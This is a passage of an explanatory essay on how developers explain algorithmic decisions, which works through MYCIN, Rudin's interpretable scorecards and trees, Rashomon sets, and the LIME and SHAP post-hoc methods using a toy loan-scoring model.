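# How developers can explain an algorithm's conclusions in simple terms

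## What has to be explained, by whom and to whom

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by definite steps. Banks use algorithms to decide on loans, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and some courts use them to predict whether a defendant will offend again. People who receive these conclusions, or who answer for them, often want to know how the algorithm reached them, so they turn to the developer, meaning the person or team that wrote, trained or released it. The developer has to explain, in words a lay reader can follow, why the algorithm concluded what it did, and has to know beforehand what it will conclude about new cases. Research on both is called "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", and it uses its terms inconsistently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable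 without defining the word.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a person who asks why the bank turned down her loan and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". They accept that this is a reason for the refusal, but say it explains about as much as "because I said so" does to a child who wanted more candy. In their account, an explanation has to fit the purpose of the question and enable the asker to act in a more informed way.

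### Written rules and learned models

How hard it is for a developer to explain an algorithm's conclusions depends on where the algorithm's behaviour came from. In a conventional program, a programmer wrote the rules. If a bank's software rejects everyone under 18, a line in the code compares the applicant's age with 18. The programmer can point to that line and usually say why it is there.

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data. Its developer chooses the data (say, records of past borrowers and whether each repaid), an objective (a measure of error for training to reduce) and an architecture (the general form of the calculation, with a great many adjustable numbers left open). Training sets these numbers by shifting them a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the error, until further shifting hardly helps. The developer wrote the code for the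 training and the arithmetic and can read all of it, but what the model does with a given applicant depends on the fitted numbers, which nobody chose.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) points out that a single AI decision may rest on thousands or millions of factors. The paper reprints a well-known case in which an image recogniser labelled a photograph "panda" and then, after a change too small for a person to see, "gibbon". Engineers could not look up the reason for the switch because none of them had written a rule for it.

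Outsiders can find a program opaque simply because its owner keeps it secret or because they cannot read code. Besold and Uckelman take both reasons from a list by Burrell. The list also includes the mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, which makes a program opaque to its developer as well.

### How rule-based programs explained themselves

MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, shows how explanation worked when people had written all the rules. It advised physicians on bacterial infections, using if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. Each rule had a number for the strength of its conclusion. The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in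 the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the team realized that an English version would also show a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program produced its explanations. The rules were combinations of 60 building blocks, each with a template for putting it into English, so the program could translate any rule, including new ones, without anyone writing text for it. It also kept a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried and the clause on which a rule had failed. The physician could move up that record by typing WHY and down it by typing HOW. In the sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program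 replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists three facts already established, and prints the rule it is working on: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician types HOW about one of the three facts, a laboratory stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

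MYCIN's explanations were true of the program, since the rules it displayed were the rules it had just run. Clancey (1983) found their weakness when he tried to teach medical students from them, as he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but the rule base did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Other behaviour had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the numbering was often the only reason it asked one question before another. Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

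Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, had the same complaint about a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. The program explained itself by translating its own code. For a patient with a thyroid condition, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, in the middle of several lines of record-keeping, but never plainly stated that it would lower the dose. Swartout compared such programs to a cook who bakes a good cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

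His remedy was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser. XPLAIN started from facts about the heart and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes it more dangerous. It broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller steps and stored the fact and the principle behind each one. If a physician asked why the adviser needed the level of potassium in the blood, it could then explain the reason. Low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can cause a dangerous rhythm, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

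XPLAIN could give a much better explanation than MYCIN, but only because somebody already knew the medicine. With a learned model, there may be no expert who knows the intermediate reasons, so a system like XPLAIN would have nothing to store. The developer has to study the finished model much as an outsider would, although with better access.

### A loan model with eight cases

As a running toy example, suppose a bank scores applicants on three yes/no features: whether they have a stable income (S), have missed a payment (M) and have a long credit history (H). Each letter is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

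Score = 50 + 20S − 30M + 20SH

The bank approves at 60 or more. The last term multiplies S by H, so it adds 20 points only for applicants who have both. A long history without a stable income earns nothing. There are eight possible applicants:

| Stable income (S) | Missed payment (M) | Long history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 50 | refuse |
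| no | yes | no | 20 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 20 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 70 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 90 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 60 | approve |

So the bank lends to people who have only a stable income, a stable income and a long history, or all three features. The applicant in this example has a stable income and a missed payment but no long history. She scores 40, and the bank refuses her.

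A loan manager might have written this formula as bank policy, or a training procedure might have fitted it to old loan records. The table would have the same eight rows either way, but the manager could say why a missed payment takes off 30 points rather than 25. For the fitted formula, the best available explanation is that 30 matched the records. This example is also unrealistically easy to explain, because a small table describes the model completely. With thirty yes/no features, the table would have over a billion rows.

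### What makes an explanation a good one

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. An individual explanation, which researchers more often call "local", describes why the model gave one particular output. The loan formula is its own global explanation, and what the bank tells the refused applicant about her 40 points is an individual one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need global explanations to do science or look for bias, and individual ones to justify a decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the equations of an epidemic model as an example of a global explanation and warns that one is often impossible to give for complex, deep models. The boundary between the two kinds is a little unclear. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*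 (2019) treats small deviations from the input as local too, so an individual explanation of the 40 points would also cover what happens if one of the applicant's answers changes.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with an explanation that merely sounds right, which they call plausible. The sentence "a long credit history raises your score" would sound right to any banker, but it is false for the four applicants without a stable income, who score 50 or 20 whether their history is long or short. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

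They also argue that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by how convincing it sounds, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Judging faithfulness takes a test, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the old requirement from the philosophy of science that the test must be able to refute the explanation. Such a test is easy to run on the loan model. If an applicant has no stable income, changing the history from short to long does not change the score.

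Strict faithfulness is probably too much to ask of any explanation shorter than the model. An explanation that approximates the model loses information, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore assess how faithful an explanation is and for which cases. The sentence about credit history, for example, is true of applicants with a stable income and useless for the rest. Besold and Uckelman are more permissive and hold that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth, as superseded models of the atom did. In the literature on language models (programs that produce text), "faithful" has a second meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the user's input from faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Only faithfulness to the decision process matters for explaining a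 conclusion.

An explanation is simple if it takes the reader little effort to understand. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental work an explanation demands, though they concede that the formulas researchers use for it in effect measure size. A shorter explanation can take more work to understand. The loan formula is much shorter than the table, but someone who last did algebra at school will probably learn more from the table. Simpler explanations also tend to be less faithful to the algorithm.

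A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can use the input and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan model easily meets this definition. Lipton warns against calling a whole family of models simulatable, because a long list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an output) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees.

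Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the same idea to explanations. In their tests, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, or sees the output too and says what would have to change to get a different one. Simulatability then means how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that many explanations reveal the output, so the test needs some care. Weld and Bansal prefer to ask only whether a user can predict the effect of a change. This is a weaker requirement, because someone who knows only that a missed payment lowers a score by 30 points can predict that change for every applicant but can't calculate anyone's score.

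Explaining an output afterwards is different from predicting it. Besold and Uckelman observe that before a decision a developer can explain only the mechanism, unless the model is simple and fully specified, while afterwards the developer can also explain the particulars of the case. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that she was refused because of her missed payment. That is fair, since she would have scored 70 without the missed payment. But if a friend with a stable income, a missed payment and a long history hears this explanation, he will expect a refusal, yet he will score exactly 60 points and get his loan. Conversely, a clerk with the table can predict every decision without knowing what the columns mean.

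### Who is asking

The developer wants to know where the model goes wrong and what it will do after release. Shortliffe's command for displaying rules served that purpose before any physician saw it.

The user, such as a loan officer or a doctor, wants to know whether to rely on the output in the case at hand. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a computer consultant. Users need different things explained. When Swartout had medical students and fellows try the digitalis program in 1979, some asked how it had calculated a figure, some asked why its advice made sense, and others did not understand its questions.

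The subject of a decision wants to know why she got that result and what she could change, and in some places the law supports her. Subhash and colleagues infer that a loan applicant needs a short list in which every change the bank names would actually alter the outcome. They contrast her with a scientist studying protein interactions, who has hours available and would rather rule out a few false leads than miss a true one.

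An auditor, inside the company or at a regulator, asks whether the model behaves acceptably for everyone it affects. Accuracy figures are not enough to answer this. Lipton points out that they give little assurance that predictions of reoffending are free of racial discrimination. The auditor may need to check the explanations as well, because they can be more accurate for some groups than for others.

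One text is unlikely to serve all four. Besold and Uckelman conclude that no single answer is guaranteed to explain anything to everyone.

### Five views on what developers should do

The most demanding view is that developers should build an interpretable model, one small or regular enough for a person to follow from input to output, so that the model is its own explanation. Others would keep a complex model where it performs better and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of each decision. A tempting option with language models is to ask the model why it answered as it did and pass on its self-explanation. Others want to read the reasons from the model's internal computation. Still others would test the model's behaviour thoroughly and publish its purpose, its results and where it fails, without trying to explain its reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim provide a precedent for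 this last position with postal code sorting and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which are used without a requirement to explain their decisions.

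## Writing models simple enough to explain themselves

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training a black box (a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret) and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, the developer could use it instead. But if it agrees only, say, 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

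A second model can reproduce an algorithm's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the journalists' model could predict the scores well from a feature that COMPAS does not use.

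With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin notes that a judge who can see that a score ignores the seriousness of the current crime knows to consider it separately, and that short models leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, well over half of questionnaires will contain a mistake.

Rudin's argument works best against a second model that imitates the whole of the first. A bank can make a true statement about one decision without copying its model, for instance that the applicant would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough when the stakes are high, and would prefer the bank to release a model that anyone could check.

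### Scorecards

A scorecard is a short list of features with a whole number of points for each. The user adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when the criminologist Burgess used one to predict whether prisoners would violate parole. His scorecard gave them points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

The bank in the running example could use a scorecard that gives 3 points for a stable income and 1 for a long credit history, subtracts 1 for a missed payment, and sets the pass mark at 3.

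| Stable income | Missed payment | Long history | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | −1 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | approve |

All eight decisions match those of the original formula, although the card has no term for the combination of income and history. But the card's scores rank some applicants differently. Someone with none of the three features scores 50 under the formula, more than the refused applicant's 40, but gets 0 points on the card, where the refused applicant gets 2. A bank that also used the scores to set interest rates would need a different card.

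The refused applicant is one point short. To find the reasons, the bank can compare her points for each feature with the maximum. She has all 3 points for income, but she lost one point for the missed payment and another for the short history. The bank can tell her it refused her for those two reasons and that she would have got the loan if either had been different.

The order of the reasons depends on what the bank compares a refused applicant with. Suppose that 10% of approved applicants have missed a payment and 30% have a long history. Approved applicants then average −0.1 points for payments and 0.3 for history. The refused applicant is 0.9 below that average on payments and 0.3 below on history, so her missed payment becomes the main reason. A developer should choose the comparison beforehand and state it.

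Fixing the main reason for a rejection doesn't always reverse it. An applicant with no stable income, a missed payment and a short credit history scores −1 points. The lack of a stable income lowered his score the most, but gaining one would raise it only to 2, which is still too low for approval.

Writing a good card by hand is difficult. According to Rudin, a physician she worked with spent months adding, removing and rounding features. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that she and Berk Ustun developed, searches for the card with the smallest value of

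average logistic loss + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

where the points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The logistic loss is a penalty that grows as the card becomes more confidently wrong about a training case, and λ is the price of adding a feature. With 30 features, there are 21³⁰ possible cards, a number with 40 digits, so RiskSLIM uses methods from integer optimisation to rule out most of them without trying them. Rudin gives an example with five features that predicts arrest within three years of release. Someone who gets a point for being 18 to 24, a point for two or more prior arrests and nothing else has 2 points, which the card converts to a risk of 73.1%.

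### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree for the loan example needs only three questions. If the applicant has no stable income, refuse. If she has one and has never missed a payment, approve. If she has missed a payment, approve only if she has a long history. This tree has four endings, or leaves.

Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, build a tree one question at a time. They pick whichever question helps most at that point and prune the result afterwards. Since they never reconsider the whole tree, they may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. Rudin's group instead looks for the tree with the smallest value of

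share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves)

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. This can harm small groups. Removing the question about credit history from the loan tree saves one leaf and misclassifies only the applicants with a stable income, a missed payment and a long history. If they make up 0.5% of the records, the algorithm will remove the question, and the bank will refuse all of them.

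CORELS is an algorithm that finds the best list of if-then rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS and that CORELS took less than a minute to prove that no other list scored better on its own measure.

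### Additive models with pairwise terms

Scorecards and small trees are sometimes too crude. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of age, which in a linear model has to raise or lower the risk by the same amount every year. The risk of reoffending actually falls with age and then levels off. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. An explainable boosting machine also has terms for selected pairs of features:

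g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fⱼₖ is a surface for the pair j and k. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense, usually log-odds for a probability. The loan formula already has this form, with a starting value of 50, single-feature terms 20S and −30M, and one pairwise term, 20SH.

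The algorithm cycles through the features many times. At each step, it uses only one feature to fit a very small tree to the remaining error, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the pairs of features that reduce the error most. A curve may combine thousands of small trees, but the developer can add them up and print one graph per feature. For any applicant, the developer reads one value from each graph and adds the values, as with a scorecard.

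In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One rule-learning program learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not see whether it had learned the same pattern or others like it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the pneumonia problem. The effect of asthma was visible in its own term, where a developer could correct it.

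A physician still had to recognize that the term was wrong. Post-hoc methods can expose mistakes too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine, and she grants that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires complex models, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In the same paper, he noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which four characters give different accounts of a crime. Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues think the Rashomon effect largely resolves the Occam dilemma.

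The Rashomon set is all the models in some class whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the best model's error. One argument for expecting a simple model in this set starts with noise. Two applicants can have identical records, and one repays while the other doesn't, so no model can be right about both. This noise makes the error vary more, and complex models then do worse on new cases than on the cases they learned from. A sensible developer responds by choosing from a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction perform about equally well.

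The other premise is that simple functions can approximate complex ones. If very many models are good, some will form clusters of models that behave almost identically. A large enough cluster around a complex model will usually include a simpler one, which is also good because every model in the cluster is.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this. If at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, then with probability 1 − ε

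training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where b is the largest possible loss on one case and n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% probability, the last term comes to about 1.2 percentage points.

To show how often the condition might hold, they imagine a class of 100,000 models of which 1% are good, and draw the "simple" models from it at random. Drawing 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with at least 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the draw must include 5,156. They admit that nobody would choose simple models this way, but the random draw represents the assumption that simple models are spread fairly evenly among complex ones.

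This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and a developer cannot check it directly because it concerns errors on the whole population. As an indirect test, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms, such as neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. If they all perform about the same, the set of good models is probably large, and the developer is more likely to find a simple one.

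*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that methods for listing every good rule-based model scale poorly as the number of candidate rules grows. For sparse decision trees, Heile, McTavish and colleagues report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) an approximate method that finds almost all of the good trees using far less time and memory.

When many models are good, the developer can choose among them. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, value this because users can ask for fairness or for a score that never falls as income rises, often without losing accuracy. But the choice also makes the reasons for a decision somewhat arbitrary. Two banks could use equally accurate scorecards and refuse the same person for different reasons. Each reason would accurately describe how that bank's scorecard works but might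 not explain why people default.

### How accurate simple models are in practice

In her 2025 essay, Rudin states that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes for most problems with tabular data (rows of cases and columns of features) and noisy outcomes. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain the model. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the company's data, and an additive model by her group won one of the prizes. In her earlier work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

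The oldest comparison comes from Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the same credit company when it was called Fair, Isaac. He told Breiman in 2001 that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception.

Most of this evidence comes from people who build interpretable models, and Hoadley's result is an anecdote, but together they are a good reason to try a simple model first on data like these. Semenova and colleagues also fitted trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public datasets. In all 52, added complexity reduced the error at first and then made little further difference, though a model from a different family might still do better.

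*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes the opposite view, that many interesting problems are too complex for intrinsically simple models. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, which would settle such disputes case by case. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would force developers to try interpretable models, which takes analysts' time and might destroy the business of a company that sells secret scores.

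### Large trees and opaque features

A tree with 20 levels of questions can have over a million leaves, which illustrates Lipton's warning about deep trees. Rudin points out that each explanation may be short even if the whole model is large, since one applicant follows only one path. That would help the applicant, but an auditor would still have to read the whole tree.

The path can also mislead. *No silver bullet* argues that even models called interpretable need explaining. In the loan tree, for example, the refused applicant's path is "stable income, missed payment, no long history", but the bank would have refused anyone with a missed payment and a short history, whatever their income. A developer who just prints the path includes her income as a condition, although it made no difference to the refusal.

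Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, compare features to an alphabet and the method of explanation to a grammar. They trained a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a page of a medieval Bible, and limited it to five levels to keep the rules readable. It was right only about 60% of the time. The rule for one copyist has two alternative sets of conditions. The first set has five conditions, including an intercolumnar distance above −0.10 and an "exploitation" of at most 0.05. Because these measurements are rescaled, a reader can follow every step of the rule without knowing what it means about the page.

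### Simple final steps on complex networks

Images and text don't come with a list of meaningful features. Rudin concedes in her 2025 essay that neural networks dominate both fields. She attributes this to the lack of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and says the argument from many good models therefore applies less. Developers who want interpretability here often use a neural network to compute the features and make only the final step simple.

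For images, Rudin's group built a network that finds typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. It measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble these parts and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She says these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A user can see which two heads the network matched, but not whether the match depends on the beak or the background, because the measure of similarity is also learned.

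In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) do something similar for text. They train a language model as usual, take the list of numbers it computes for each text just before its final layer, and give those numbers to a simple classifier. One such classifier finds the training texts most similar to the new one and predicts the most common label among them. Those training texts are the explanation.

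They tested three networks on about 9,900 statements labelled toxic or harmless, and on 569,000 sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The voting classifier stayed within about 1% of the original networks' accuracy on both. The decision trees' accuracy barely changed in the toxicity task, but with two of the networks the share of toxic statements they caught fell by roughly 10% and 12%.

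These explanations are faithful to the simple classifier, which can disagree with the underlying network. They also don't explain why the network places two texts close together. They can be long, too. To reverse the voting classifier's decision on a toxic statement, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 training texts. Su and colleagues did not test whether readers find the examples useful.

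The most ambitious attempt is a general-purpose language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts just before its output. They built a library of over 33,000 labelled concepts and trained the model to recognise them in text. A language model chooses each piece of a word by giving every candidate a score, and in Steerling that score is an exact sum:

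score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts have labels from the library. Training also produces unknown concepts, which have no labels. The remainder is whatever neither group captures. A developer can rank the concepts by how much each contributed to a passage, and can strengthen or weaken one to change what the model writes. The company reports that Steerling's benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

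Here too, only the last step is simple. The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters, and an ordinary network computes how active each concept is. The company's measure of how much of the output passes through concepts includes unlabelled ones, so a high figure does not mean a developer can put the reasons into words. Even when a concept is labelled, the developer learns only that a topic such as credit risk raised a word's score, not what in the applicant's file made that concept active.

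## Explaining a complex model's decisions one at a time

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know why she was refused and has little interest in how the bank's model treats everyone else. Many developers therefore keep the most accurate model they have and use a separate method to explain single decisions when somebody asks. The explanation can be short even if the model is enormous, because it only has to be right about one case and perhaps similar cases.

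Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for this approach in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They accept that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful to it, but think a developer can still accurately describe how the model behaves near one input. Their method works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It also partly answers Rudin's objection to imitation models. An imitation that is wrong about 10% of all applicants may be right about one particular applicant and those who resemble her, and the developer can measure whether it is.

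Rudin herself accepts part of the case. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, argues for interpretable models wherever they are feasible but acknowledges that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. For these models, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

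Ribeiro and colleagues' method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The developer first divides the input into parts that a reader would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input by removing parts at random, runs the model on every copy, and fits a small, readable model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

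L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and x is the input. The first term, L, is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The proximity term πₓ(z) gives more weight to copies close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In their experiments, it rules out explanations with more than a chosen number of features.

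For the refused applicant, who has a stable income and a missed payment but no long history, an altered copy is an application with some of her three answers flipped. Suppose each flipped answer halves the weight of a copy, which the proximity formula allows for a suitable σ. There are only eight possible applications, so LIME can use them all and doesn't need to sample. The best-fitting weighted sum is

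approximate score = 45.6 + 26.7S − 30M + 13.3H

The approximation gives her 42.2 points, close to the true 40, and its figure for the missed payment is exactly right. But her friend, who has the same answers except for a long credit history, gets 55.6 points from the approximation and 60 from the real model. A bank that relied on the approximation would wrongly tell her that a long credit history would not have got her the loan.

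The error comes from the width of the neighbourhood, σ. As σ shrinks, the three numbers approach +20, −30 and +20, which are the true effects of each feature when her other answers stay the same. If all eight applications count equally, the numbers are +30, −30 and +10. Income then looks three times as important as history, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Moshkovitz and colleagues give LIME's neighbourhood as an example of a setting whose meaning nobody has spelled out. The cap on length matters too, because LIME drops credit history if the bank allows only two features.

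LIME can still reveal serious mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and correctly labeled 94% of the held-back test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. People with no background in machine learning then read LIME's explanations and marked words that looked irrelevant. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

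The same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is easy for LIME to point to because it occupies a patch of the picture. The researchers acknowledge that LIME would do worse with a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since no patch is responsible for the colour. If a model is far from linear even close to the input, no weighted sum may describe it well. LIME can measure how badly the sum fits, and the researchers suggest showing the user that figure.

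### Shapley attribution: sharing out the score

An attribution compares the model's output for the applicant with its output for a baseline, which is a reference input or group of inputs, and divides the difference among the features. The most popular way to divide it comes from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share a coalition's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his rule to models under the name SHAP.

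The calculation starts with the baseline application and changes the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features have already changed, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. For feature i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i. The term v(T) is the score when the features in T have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

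The friend's case shows why the order matters. He has all three features and scores 60, while a baseline applicant with none of them scores 50. If his income comes before his history, each adds 20 points. If his history comes first, it adds nothing, and his income then adds 40. On average, income adds 30 points and history adds 10. The missed payment subtracts 30 in every order, and the three shares add up to the 10-point difference between his score and the baseline.

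For the refused applicant, the answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Stable income | Missed payment | Long history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers "no" | 50 | +20 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
| Stable income and long history, no missed payment | 90 | 0 | −30 | −20 | −50 |
| Average of all eight applications | 50 | +12.5 | −15 | −7.5 | −10 |

All three rows are correct. Someone who answered "no" to everything also lacks a long history, so the applicant's short history can't explain any difference between their scores. Compared with the ideal borrower, she loses 20 points for her short history and gains none for her income, because the ideal borrower also has a stable income. The third row has the same baseline score as the first but divides the ten points differently.

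In the first row, credit history gets zero, even though a long history would have added exactly the 20 points she needed to get the loan. Her answer to that question is the same as the baseline's, so replacing the baseline's answer with hers doesn't change the score. The attribution covers only the differences between her and the baseline, not what would happen if she gave an answer that neither of them gave. A customer who reads "credit history: 0" may easily conclude that her history is irrelevant and stop trying to build one.

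Lundberg and Lee require that a feature absent from the input get a share of zero, which they call missingness. They also require local accuracy, which means that the baseline score and the shares add up to the model's output, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, its share must not fall. They prove that only Shapley's rule meets all three requirements.

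The proof leaves open which baseline to use and what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common conventions for absent features. One replaces them with baseline values, and the other averages the model's output over people who share the features already present. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent of one another. Suppose the bank's model never reads an applicant's postcode, but people in her postcode tend to have stable incomes. The first convention gives the postcode zero points, while the second can give it several, because knowing the postcode raises the expected score.

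The cost of the calculation is another difficulty, since the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME but has no complexity penalty, and it weights a copy that keeps k of the n features by

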